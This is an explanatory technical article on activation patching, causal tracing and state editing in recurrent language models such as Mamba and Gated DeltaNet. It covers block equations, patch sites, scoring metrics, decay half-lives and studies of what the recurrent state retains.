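# Patching, tracing and editing the recurrent state of language models

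## What a recurrent model carries forward, and how activation patching works

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Most large language models are transformers. Recurrent language models, a smaller family, process the tokens in order and store information from them in a fixed-size memory called the recurrent state. This family includes Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023), and the later RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet.

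Interpretability research tries to find out which computations inside such a network produce a given output. Several of its methods intervene on the network. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Causal tracing uses patching to map where a model recalls a fact, and rank-one editing alters a weight matrix so that the model answers a question differently from then on. Researchers developed these methods on transformers, which keep a separate record for each token. A recurrent layer keeps no such records, but researchers can intervene on either its weights, which hold what the model learned in training, or its recurrent state, which holds what the model has taken from the prompt.

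### One state instead of a record per token

In a transformer, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores both. When a later token arrives, the layer compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token. Gu and Dao argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all. Storing each token's vectors separately also makes intervention convenient, because one can replace the seventh token's key and value, for example, and leave the rest of the cache unchanged.

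A recurrent layer has a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. Each token shrinks the existing numbers and adds its own contribution, so after fifty tokens an entry may blend fifty contributions. The fixed size keeps the computation per token constant, but the model's performance depends on how well the state compresses earlier tokens. If the state has lost a name, no later layer can retrieve it from that state.

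### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, with no attention layers and no separate feed-forward layers. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, to which every block adds its output. The symbol $r_t$ denotes this vector at position $t$ as it enters a block. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists the block's operations and the shape of every tensor. The steps below use the sizes of the paper's model, mamba-370m, which has 370 million parameters and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide.

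1. The input projection normalizes $r_t$ and multiplies it by two learned matrices, giving two vectors of 2,048 numbers. The vector $a_t$ heads for the recurrent state. The other one bypasses the state and will serve as the output gate. Each of the 2,048 coordinates is a channel.
2. The short convolution replaces each channel of $a_t$ by a weighted sum of its current value and its values at the three tokens before. Every channel has its own four weights.
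3. The SiLU function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) = v \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(v)$, acts on each number separately. The result is $x_t$.
4. The state update shrinks the old state and adds the write, the new token's contribution: $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$.
5. The read turns the state back into one number per channel: $y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$.
6. The output gate multiplies $y_t$, channel by channel, by $g_t$, the SiLU of the bypassing vector from step 1.
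7. The output projection maps the 2,048 products back to a vector $o_t$ of 1,024 numbers.
8. The block adds $o_t$ to the residual stream, and $r_t + o_t$ enters the next block.

Steps 4 and 5 need a closer look, because the compact equations hide how many separate recurrences run side by side. Each channel $e$ has its own little state $h_{t,e}$ of 16 numbers, and its input $x_{t,e}$ is a single number:

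$$h_{t,e} = A_{t,e} \odot h_{t-1,e} + B_{t,e}\, x_{t,e}, \qquad y_{t,e} = C_t \cdot h_{t,e} + D_e\, x_{t,e}.$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The coefficients come from the token itself:

$$\Delta_{t,e} = \mathrm{softplus}(w_e \cdot x_t + b_e), \quad A_{t,e} = \exp(-\Delta_{t,e}\, e^{A^{\log}_e}), \quad B_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e}\, W_B x_t, \quad C_t = W_C x_t.$$

Softplus, $\log(1+e^v)$, is always positive, so the exponent in $A_{t,e}$ is always negative and every entry of $A_{t,e}$ lies between 0 and 1. These entries are the decay factors. (Gu and Dao print a longer formula for $B_{t,e}$; the two nearly coincide when $\Delta_{t,e}$ is small.)

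The step size $\Delta$, the write direction $B$ and the read direction $C$ depend on the input, and so do the decay factors, through $\Delta$. $A^{\log}$, $D$, the convolution's weights and the projection matrices are fixed after training. The output gate also varies with the token, but it acts only at that position and doesn't affect what the state keeps. Because $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on all 2,048 channels of $x_t$, altering a few of those channels also alters how much every channel forgets at that token and what it writes.

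Gu and Dao explain the role of $\Delta$ with a special case. With one state entry per channel, and with $A$ and $B$ set to simple constants before the step size enters, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-\gamma_t)\,h_{t-1} + \gamma_t x_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When $\gamma_t$ is near 1 the token overwrites the state, and when it is near 0 the token passes without leaving a trace. The full model behaves in a similar way: a large $\Delta$ wipes the old state and makes the write strong, a small one does the reverse. Their ablation on models of about 350 million parameters gives an idea of how much this matters. With none of the three quantities depending on the input, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 10.93. Making only $\Delta$ input-dependent brought it to 9.81, and making all three so brought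 it to 8.71.

Of the eight steps, only the short convolution and the state update carry information from one token position to another.

The letter $h$ means different things in different papers. Gu and Dao, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, use it for the recurrent state, as in the equations above. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses it for the residual stream, so "restoring $h$" describes a different experiment there. Its $a$, $g$ and $o$ match the letters above, and its $s$ is the read $y$. The `hidden_states` output described on Hugging Face's *Mamba* documentation page contains the outputs of the layers, one vector per token, but not the recurrent state. From here on, $h$ is always the recurrent state and $r$ is always the residual stream.

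### How large the state is, and how to get hold of it

Each layer has its own state, with 16 entries per channel and twice as many channels as the width of the residual stream. Mamba-2.8b, the largest model of the original family and the one Sharma and colleagues used, has 64 layers and a residual stream of width 2,560.

| | mamba-370m | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 64 |
| Width of the residual stream | 1,024 | 2,560 |
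| Channels | 2,048 | 5,120 |
| State entries per layer (channels × 16) | 32,768 | 81,920 |
| State entries in total | 1,572,864 | 5,242,880 |
| Convolution buffer per layer (channels × 3) | 6,144 | 15,360 |
| Convolution buffer in total | 294,912 | 983,040 |

The recurrent model's five million numbers are as many as a transformer of roughly equal size stores after 32 tokens. Two Mamba blocks replace one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, so the comparable transformer has the same width and half as many layers. With ordinary attention, it stores 2 × 2,560 × 32 = 163,840 numbers per token, which reaches 5,242,880 after 32 tokens. The same calculation for mamba-370m also gives 32 tokens. Beyond a couple of sentences, then, the recurrent model has less room for its context than the transformer, and the gap widens with every token. Later recurrent designs carry more. In Mamba-2 the state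 is a matrix, and each Mamba-2 layer of Nemotron 3 Super, a hybrid model that also has attention layers, holds 1,048,576 entries.

The safest source for these dimensions is the checkpoint's own configuration file. Hugging Face's default configuration has a width of 768 and 32 layers, so a state built from it would not fit Mamba-2.8b, even though the documentation describes the resulting model as similar.

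Gu and Dao's fast implementation makes it hard to read or replace $h_t$ in the middle of a prompt, because it keeps the intermediate states in the graphics processor's small on-chip memory and sends only the reads $y_t$ back to main memory. An ordinary hook, a function that intercepts a tensor as the program computes it, therefore cannot access these states. One has to either use a slower implementation that computes each state explicitly, or run the prompt only through position $t$ and take the cache that the library returns, which holds the state at the last step.

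Besides the recurrent state, that cache contains the convolution buffer, which holds the values $a_{t-2}$, $a_{t-1}$ and $a_t$. The short convolution needs these values at token $t+1$, and they cannot be recovered from $h_t$. Hugging Face's cache object holds both the state matrices and the convolutional states. In vLLM, a library for running models, the code in the *mamba mixer* source file passes the stored convolution state to the filter at every decoding step.

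If someone restores only $h_t$ and lets the run continue, the convolution at the next token mixes the new $a_{t+1}$ with whatever is in the buffer, which is zeros in a fresh cache or the tail of another prompt if the state came from elsewhere. The resulting $x_{t+1}$ is wrong, and since $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ all derive from it, forgetting, writing and reading go wrong too. The buffer clears after three tokens, but the faulty writes stay in the state until they decay. In mamba-370m the damage would be slightly smaller, because the convolution weights for the oldest of the four positions are always zero (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect a bug in the training code), so the filter reaches back only two tokens.

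### Copying a value from one run into another

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In the donor run, we run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations. In the recipient run, we run it on the Colosseum prompt but replace the activation at one chosen site with the saved one, then let the model compute everything after that site as usual. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the site carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. We repeat this for every layer and position of interest. In a Mamba model, the site might be the residual stream $r_t$, the state $h_t$, the read $y_t$, the gate $g_t$ or the block's output $o_t$.

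The technique goes by several names, including interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines interchange intervention. It treats the network as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. An interchange intervention replaces the functions of some variables with constants, which are the values those variables take under a different input. Variables that depend on the patched ones are then recomputed, while variables that don't depend on them keep their values from the recipient run.

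Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried, including that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place, and which place it is. Zeroing also tends to push the model into conditions that did not occur in training. Copying an activation from another prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the experimenter can choose what to test by choosing the donor prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a donor prompt in Italian about the Colosseum would locate where the model represents the language, while replacing "the city of" with "the country of" would locate where it represents which attribute to recall. However, patching does not reveal information that the prompts have in common. A component that represents only that the answer is a place will show no effect in the Colosseum and Louvre experiment, however much the model relies on it.

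The two prompts also have to line up, because a patch at position 5 makes sense only if position 5 has the same role in both runs. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched single positions, they used only the three sentence templates in which the names fall on the same token positions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching reward models (models that score the answers of other models), handles pairs of unequal length by copying activations only up to the length of the shorter text.

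*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even with matched prompts, a pasted value may conflict with the rest of the run it is pasted into. This might happen with a recurrent state because the state carries traces of the donor's entire prompt.

### Which run donates

Most experiments use a clean prompt, which elicits the behavior under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Researchers can copy activations from either run into the other, and what the result means depends on the direction.

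Activation patching can run in two directions, and the two tests are not symmetric. Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, pastes clean values into a corrupted run to test whether restoring one site's activation is enough to bring back the right answer. Noising pastes corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the right answer depends on that site's activation.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies both words and both components, because corrupting any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring just the copied "Nobel" or just "Peace" doesn't recover the completion,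 because the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already incorporates everything upstream. A site that is sufficient to restore the completion may therefore just be where the relevant information has already arrived. In a recurrent model, information accumulates along the text as well as up the layers, so the state after the last token of a prompt has taken in something from every token before it.

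Restoring components works better than noising them when the components are redundant. If either of two components can do the job alone, noising one changes nothing, so noising each in turn misses both, whereas restoring either one brings the answer back. Some transformers have this kind of redundancy, with normally idle attention heads taking over when researchers disable the ones that usually do the task. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, which leaves the disabled component visible but makes it look much less important than it was.

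### Scoring the result

Sharma and colleagues score a patch by the probability of the correct answer. Their clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played", with the answer "basketball", and the corrupted prompt the same sentence about Pelé, where the model answers "soccer". They run the model three times, on the clean prompt, on the corrupted prompt, and on the corrupted prompt with one clean activation pasted in. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the indirect effect of the patched site is

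$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let $L$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, where the wrong answer is the one that the corrupted prompt makes correct. The normalized logit difference is

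$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{|L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}|}.$$

It too is 1 when the patched run behaves like the clean one and 0 when it behaves like the corrupted one, and it can stray outside that range. The absolute value is their own addition. On examples where the model prefers the wrong answer even on the clean prompt, the plain ratio would reward a patch for making the model more wrong. (A side effect is that where $L_{\text{clean}}$ lies below $L_{\text{corrupted}}$, a perfect return to clean behavior scores −1.)

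The two scores can differ, as in this invented example. Suppose only "basketball" and "soccer" have any real probability. $L$ is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and three different patches bring it to −2, 0 and 2. The probability of "basketball" is then 0.982 in the clean run and 0.018 in the corrupted run.

| $L$ after the patch | Probability of "basketball" | Indirect effect | Normalized logit difference |
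|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Going from −4 to −2 and going from −2 to 0 are equal steps in logits, but the second raises the probability about four times as much. Measuring in probability makes effects look larger when two answers are about equally likely and smaller otherwise, so a map of indirect effects measured this way tends to look sharper than the underlying computation is.

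This happens in real models too. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the feed-forward layers of the transformer GPT-2 XL. They compared how strongly the last token of the subject, the position usually credited with factual recall, stood out under each metric. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, their ratio for that token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they instead added random noise to the subject's embedding, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

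Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because the parts of a network add their contributions to the residual stream and logits are close to a linear function of that sum. But the logit difference can mislead when the corrupted run puts high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model and flattens all its predictions then lowers the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery. They suggest also looking at the two logits separately, and computing several metrics every time, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

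The two Mamba studies differ in patching direction and in scale, so their scores are not directly comparable. Sharma and colleagues mostly paste clean values into corrupted runs and report indirect effects in probability. In their main patching experiments, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso paste corrupted values into clean runs and report the normalized logit difference. They plot one minus this score, so a high value marks a site whose corruption did harm.

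## Choosing the site: how a change at one position reaches every later one

After a patch, the model recomputes everything that depends on the new value. In a recurrent layer, that can include every later token, depending on where in the block the patch is made. A patched recurrent state stays in the layer's memory and fades at a rate set by the later tokens. Patching the output gate at the same layer and token doesn't affect that layer's later positions. The same score can therefore mean different things at different sites.

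### The recurrence written out

Starting from an empty state, the first token leaves $h_1 = B_1x_1$. At the second token the layer multiplies this by $A_2$ and adds the new write, which gives $h_2 = A_2 \odot B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$. Carrying on to token $q$ gives

$$h_q=\sum_{j=1}^{q}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{q}A_k\Big)\odot B_j x_j .$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derive this sum for a single channel and extract a kind of attention matrix from it. Since token $q$ reads the state with $C_q$, the input $x_j$ enters the read $y_q$ with the weight

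$$\tilde\alpha_{q,j}=C_q\cdot\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{q}A_k \odot B_j\Big).$$

It acts as an attention weight, but without a softmax, so the weights for one token need not add up to 1 and can be negative.

Now add a vector $d$ to the state at token $t$. If the patch pastes in the donor's state, $d$ is the donor's state minus the recipient's. At token $t+1$ the patched run and the unpatched run multiply their states by the same $A_{t+1}$ and add the same write. Subtract one run from the other and the writes cancel, leaving $A_{t+1}\odot d$. Every further token multiplies what is left by its own decay factors, so that at token $q$

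$$h'_q-h_q=\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{q}A_k\Big)\odot d .$$

The product starts at $t+1$ because the decay at token $t$ took place before the patch.

Within the layer this is exact, because the inputs $x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \ldots$ come from the residual stream entering the block, which this layer's state cannot affect. The later decay factors, writes, read directions and output gates therefore all keep the recipient's values. Doubling $d$ doubles the change in every later state and read. It also doubles the change in the block's output, because the gate multiplies the read by an unchanged number and the output projection is linear. To test patching code, one can paste in half the difference and check that the later reads in that layer move half as far.

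Ali and colleagues also point out that the state entries do not interact, since each decay factor multiplies only its own entry. A change to one of a channel's 16 entries stays in that entry until the read adds the entries together. Patching a few entries therefore leaves the rest of that layer's state unchanged.

### Four tokens with a decay factor of 0.9

In this example, a layer has one channel and one state entry. The decay factor is 0.9 at every token, the write equals the input, and the read equals the state. The recipient's inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the donor's are 3, 0, 0, 0, so the two prompts differ only at the first token. The table gives the reads.

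| Run | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, no patch | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Donor | 3 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 2.187 |
| Recipient with the donor's input at token 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Recipient with the donor's state at token 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 2.187 |
| Recipient with the donor's read at token 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Patching the input at token 2 does nothing because it replaces a zero with a zero. Patching the state at token 2 adds 1.8, which shrinks to 1.62 and then 1.458, and the recipient matches the donor exactly from that token onwards. This patch restores information that entered at token 1. Patching the read at token 2 corrects the output there but leaves the state at 0.9, so the later states and reads in this layer do not change.

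A second donor, with inputs 1, 1.8, 0 and 0, has states 1, 2.7, 2.43 and 2.187. Pasting in its state at token 2 produces exactly the same patched run as before, although this time the extra 1.8 came in at token 2. No measurement of the patched run can distinguish the two donors. A whole-state patch therefore shows that the information is in the state at a given token, but not which token supplied it.

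Repeating the patch at every position narrows this down. The effect begins at token 1 with the first donor and at token 2 with the second. But the first position with an effect shows only when the information reached this layer's state. The short convolution can delay a token's arrival by up to three positions, and a lower layer may already have moved the information to another position. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes models trained on a synthetic recall task in which the convolution shifts the keys by one token but not the values, so that each key enters the state together with the value that follows it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched one layer's state token by token and found an effect that began one token after the altered name and lasted to the end of the prompt.

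A long band like this is easy to over-interpret, because a high score at token 9, for example, does not mean that anything happened there. A patch at any token between the name and the end carries forward to the last token, so every position in between can score highly even if the model reads the name only once, at the end.

### What changes in the layer above

The simple rule holds only within the layer. From token $t$ onwards, the block adds a different output to the residual stream. The next block normalizes the changed stream, passes it through its own convolution, and computes new decay factors and writes from it.

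A second one-channel layer on top of the first shows how much this can matter. Its step size $\Delta$ is the softplus of the read $y$ it receives, so its decay factor $\exp(-\Delta)$ equals $1/(1+e^{y})$. At token 3, the second layer keeps 31 per cent of its old state with the unpatched read of 0.81, but only 8 per cent with the patched read of 2.43. Doubling the original patch raises the read to 4.05, and the layer then keeps less than 2 per cent. The response is no longer proportional to the patch. The patch also makes the upper layer discard most of what it had stored, including information unrelated to the difference between the prompts. A patch low in the network can therefore damage an answer by erasing information higher up.

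Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, make the same distinction for Gated DeltaNet layers. They prove several properties of a change in the decay rates for one layer with its inputs held fixed, and they measure the effect on the whole network. In the whole network, only the first recurrent layer receives the same inputs before and after the change, and only if both runs process the same text.

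### The same patch in a transformer

Transformers also spread a patch to later positions. If we replace the residual stream at token 5, the next attention layer computes a new key and value for token 5, which changes the attention output of every later token that attends to it. Those tokens then have new queries, keys and values in the layer above. As in Mamba, the effect is hard to predict beyond the first layer.

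Patching the whole state corresponds to replacing the stored keys and values of all tokens up to $t$ in one layer of a transformer. One would not expect that replacement to reveal which of the tokens mattered. A patch to a single token's key and value should instead be compared with a patch to a single write to the state.

The architectures differ mainly in which connections one can cut. In a transformer, each attention head computes a separate score for every pair of tokens. As Sharma and colleagues explain, setting the score between tokens $q$ and $k$ to minus infinity stops that head from moving anything directly from $k$ to $q$. The other connections remain, but the softmax redistributes the weight among them. A Mamba layer has no equivalent operation. One can calculate $\tilde\alpha_{q,k}$, but the state holds only the sum of all the contributions, and subtracting one of them does not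 fully isolate the connection between two tokens because the convolution has already mixed neighboring tokens.

### Eight places to patch

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) contains a compact way to see which sites reach later positions. It writes the part of a Mamba block between the input and output projections as four matrices acting on the sequence,

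$$H = W\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M ,$$

where $M$ is the short convolution, $Z$ the SiLU function, $\hat\alpha$ the recurrence and $W$ the output gate. $Z$ and $W$ are diagonal, so only $M$ and $\hat\alpha$ connect one position to another. The rightmost matrix acts first, so a patch anywhere before or inside $\hat\alpha$ reaches later positions in the same layer, and a patch after it does not. The convolution's weights are fixed after training, but the other three matrices depend on the input, so a patch ahead of the convolution also alters $Z$ and $\hat\alpha$.

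| Site | What the patch replaces at token $t$ | Later positions reached in the same layer | Question to ask with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream $r_t$ | Everything that this block and the blocks above receive at $t$ | The next three through the convolution, all of them through the state | Has the information reached this token by this depth? |
| Convolution input $a_t$ | The token's input to the convolution; the output gate keeps its own value | The next three through the convolution, all of them through the state | Does this layer need to carry something from this token? |
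| Convolution output $x_t$ (after SiLU) | The write, the decay factors and the read direction at $t$ | All, through the state only | At which position does the information enter the state? |
| Decay factor $A_t$ or step size $\Delta_t$ | How much of the old state survives; with $\Delta_t$, also the strength of the write | All, through the state | Does it matter what the layer keeps or overwrites here? |
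| Recurrent state $h_t$ | Everything the layer has stored up to $t$ | All, fading with the decay factors | Is the information in this layer's memory by now? |
| Read $y_t$ | What the layer retrieves at $t$, before gating | None | Does this layer retrieve the information here? |
| Output gate $g_t$ | The factors that multiply the read | None | Does the gating of the read matter here? |
| Block output $o_t$ | The gated read after the output projection | None | Does this block's contribution at this token matter? |

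"None" applies only to the same layer. Those three patches change the residual stream at token $t$, and the blocks above can carry the change to later tokens through their own convolutions and states.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran their patches with MambaLens, a library with named hooks for most of these places. The hook `hook_in_proj` gives access to the convolution input, `hook_ssm_input` to the convolution output after SiLU, and `hook_h.{token_pos}` to the state after one chosen token. They note that overwriting the residual stream also passes the new value directly to every later block. To change the input of only one block, they copy the stream and patch the copy.

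The convolution buffer matters again when we patch the state in the middle of a prompt, because it still holds the recipient's inputs. If the prompts differ at token $t$ and we paste in the donor's state right after it, the next three writes still mix in the recipient's version of that token. In a layer whose convolution delays a name by one token, the donor's state at the name does not contain the name yet, and the layer writes the recipient's name one step later. We can avoid this by pasting in the buffer along with the state or by patching a few tokens later.

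Patches to the decay are the least intuitive of the eight. If we replace only $A_t$ and leave the write alone, the state changes by

$$h'_t-h_t=(A'_t-A_t)\odot h_{t-1},$$

so the size of the effect depends on what was in the state already. Early in a prompt, when the state is nearly empty, such a patch has little to act on. Replacing $\Delta_t$ in Mamba does two things at once, because the step size scales the write as well as setting the decay. In Gated DeltaNet the strength of the write is a separate quantity, so one can change the forgetting and leave the write strength alone.

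Mia and Amini made use of that separation. In Qwen3.5 models, hybrids in which three out of four layers are recurrent, they multiplied the decay rate of every recurrent head (a group of channels that share a decay factor) by the same factor. Doubling the rate shortened the models' chains of reasoning on a set of mathematics problems by 12.2 to 22.6 per cent, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning in all 18 text settings they tried and lowered accuracy in 17. The experiment shows that the decay has a causal effect on what the model writes. It doesn't show where in a text the forgetting matters, because the change to the weights is permanent and acts at every token.

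### Two sites, two answers

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, intervened at different sites on the same components of Mamba-2 and got very different results. In Mamba-2, all the channels of a head share one step size. They picked out the heads whose step size rises at the marker that opens a text, about 5 per cent of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. Then they either altered the step size of these heads or silenced their output, and measured the change in the model's next-token loss in nats. An increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

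Changing the step size moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output of the same heads moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gap was largest in the 2.7-billion-parameter model when the next token was a line break. There, changing the step size moved the loss by 0.16 nats, a factor of about 1.2 in probability, and silencing the output moved it by 7.32 nats, a factor of about 1,500. Testing only the step size would have suggested that the heads hardly mattered.

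But the two interventions also differ in strength. For Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang either substituted a median value for the step size or set its input-dependent part to zero before the softplus. The second option leaves a learned constant in place, so the heads still write and forget at a default rate. In the original Mamba they set the whole step size to zero, which gives a decay factor of 1 and a write of 0, as if the token had never reached those channels. This did far more harm. On the first few tokens of a text, the loss rose by 3.02 nats in the 130-million-parameter model and 1.71 in the 2.8-billion one, compared with 3.97 and 1.87 for silencing the output. The experiment is good evidence that the Mamba-2 heads do not depend much on adjusting their step size to the token, but not that they could do without writing to the state, since neither step-size intervention in Mamba-2 stopped the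 writes.

### Half-lives

With a constant decay factor $a$, the share of a write that remains after $n$ tokens is $a^n$, which falls to one half after $\ln(1/2)/\ln a$ tokens. A state entry with $a = 0.9$ loses half of a write in about 7 tokens, and retains 12 per cent after 20 tokens and 0.003 per cent after 100. With $a = 0.99$, the half-life is 69 tokens, and the entry retains 82 per cent after 20 tokens and 37 per cent after 100. A state patch fades at the same rate, so a patch to a fast-decaying entry near the start of a long prompt has disappeared from the layer well before the answer.

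Real decay factors vary from token to token. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so for one state entry with decay rate $\lambda = e^{A^{\log}}$ the share that survives from token $t$ to token $q$ is

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{k=t+1}^{q}\Delta_k\Big).$$

Mia and Amini suggest thinking of the step size as a clock and of the decay rate as the amount of forgetting per tick. The 16 entries of a Mamba channel share one clock but have separate rates, so the same write can fade quickly in one entry and slowly in another. The clock runs at a different speed on different texts, which means that a half-life in tokens belongs to an entry and a prompt together. (In Gated DeltaNet the formula gives only an upper limit, because its update also erases part of the old content.)

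Measured time scales vary widely. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (2026) reports that every released Mamba-3 model has heads in its early layers with a memory horizon below two tokens. The horizon is the time a write takes to shrink to about 37 per cent, so these heads have decay factors below 0.61, and less than a tenth of a patch to one of them remains after five tokens. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) identifies two layers, 16 and 17, that tend to hold information for a long time. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a recurrent model with 15 heads of identical design, which split into a fast group and a slow group during training.

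Das and Zhu give a less favorable account in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*. They argue that Mamba favors recent input because the decay values that models learn collapse into a narrow range. Their remedy makes one dimension of the state a permanent memory and another a purely short-term one. The two accounts are compatible if most entries have similar decay rates and a few do not, and the next experiment found something close to that.

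### Which items in a list Mamba remembers

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found that Mamba remembers both the first and the most recent items in a list, although a layer in which everything decays should remember the most recent best. They gave Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked for the name that completed one of them. Accuracy was high at both ends of the list and low in the middle. The dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

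To explain why early items were recalled well, they looked for channels that barely decay. For each state entry, they multiplied the decay factors from the second token of the list to the last. They counted a channel as long-term memory if this product was at least 0.7 in more than 70 per cent of its entries. This criterion is demanding. If each statement takes four tokens, counting the full stop, a list of eight has 32 tokens, and an entry's decay factors must average about 0.989 to reach 0.7. For 128 statements, they must average about 0.9993, a half-life of roughly 1,000 tokens. An entry with a decay factor of 0.9 would retain only 4 per cent of its value over the eight-statement list.

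These channels clustered in certain layers, especially layer 17. Airlangga and colleagues set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement in the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels left it mostly intact. They describe the intervention as blocking early information from entering the channels. According to the update equation, a decay factor of zero at a token erases what the channel held before that token but still lets the token write to the channel, so the intervention breaks up the statement as it comes in but does not keep all of it out.

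The comparison with random channels is the most convincing part of the study. The details are less certain, because each point on the accuracy curves is based on 50 sequences and the team selected the channels using a single forward pass. They repeated the experiment on a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, where they got the largest drop with looser thresholds. The effect there was smaller for lists of 32, probably because the model had trouble recalling the first item even without the intervention.

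Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, most of all for the latest items, as expected if those items were stored in fast-decaying entries. Filler text between the patched position and the answer can therefore weaken a patch's effect, even if the site is the right one.

Mamba normally starts with a state of zeros. In a side experiment, Airlangga and colleagues filled the starting state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1, and recall of items in the middle of the list improved. Random numbers contain no information about the list, so editing the state can evidently raise accuracy without supplying the answer, perhaps by shifting how the model weighs the items it already has.

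Their explanation of why repetition hurts recall is unclear. They measured the step size on sequences in which a token recurred at regular intervals. They associate frequent repetition with small step sizes and slow forgetting in the text, but report the opposite for the early layers in one caption and link repetition to more forgetting in the abstract. The dip in accuracy is clear, but its mechanism is still unresolved.

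### What kinds of words the state loses

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tested how much of a text one can recover from the state alone. They ran a text through a frozen Mamba model and kept the final recurrent states and convolution buffers. They then trained a second Mamba model to reproduce the text, starting from these states and buffers. They trained a separate decoder for each length from 4 to 256 tokens, and scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100.

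For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the score was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better, particularly on long texts. The losses were far from uniform:

| Material, at or near 256 tokens | 130M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers missing from the reconstruction | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organizations missing | 35.8% | 12.3% |

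At 256 tokens, the small model scored 41.6 on mathematical text, compared with 69.7 on ordinary web pages and 0.5 on sequences of random numbers. It also reconstructed African American Vernacular English less well than Standard American English (59.7 against 65.3). When a text consisted of one token repeated many times, the decoder nearly always produced the right token, but it could not reproduce the number of repetitions beyond four.

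Hossain and colleagues link these losses to rarity. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (words like "the") about 16,000 times. The state lost determiners least often. This correlation across word classes doesn't establish that rarity is the cause, though the state also lost more from texts that the model predicted less well.

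A failed reconstruction may be due to the decoder, as they acknowledge. Even when reconstruction succeeds, a decoder trained for the purpose may have extracted information that the language model never uses. The percentages of missing words compare only how often each word appears in the two texts, so a number that reappears in the wrong sentence counts as retained. The paper also contradicts itself on the role of position. The text states that tokens at the beginning go missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the corresponding plot states that errors are more common at later positions. Airlangga and colleagues' lists are better evidence on that point, although their task was artificial.

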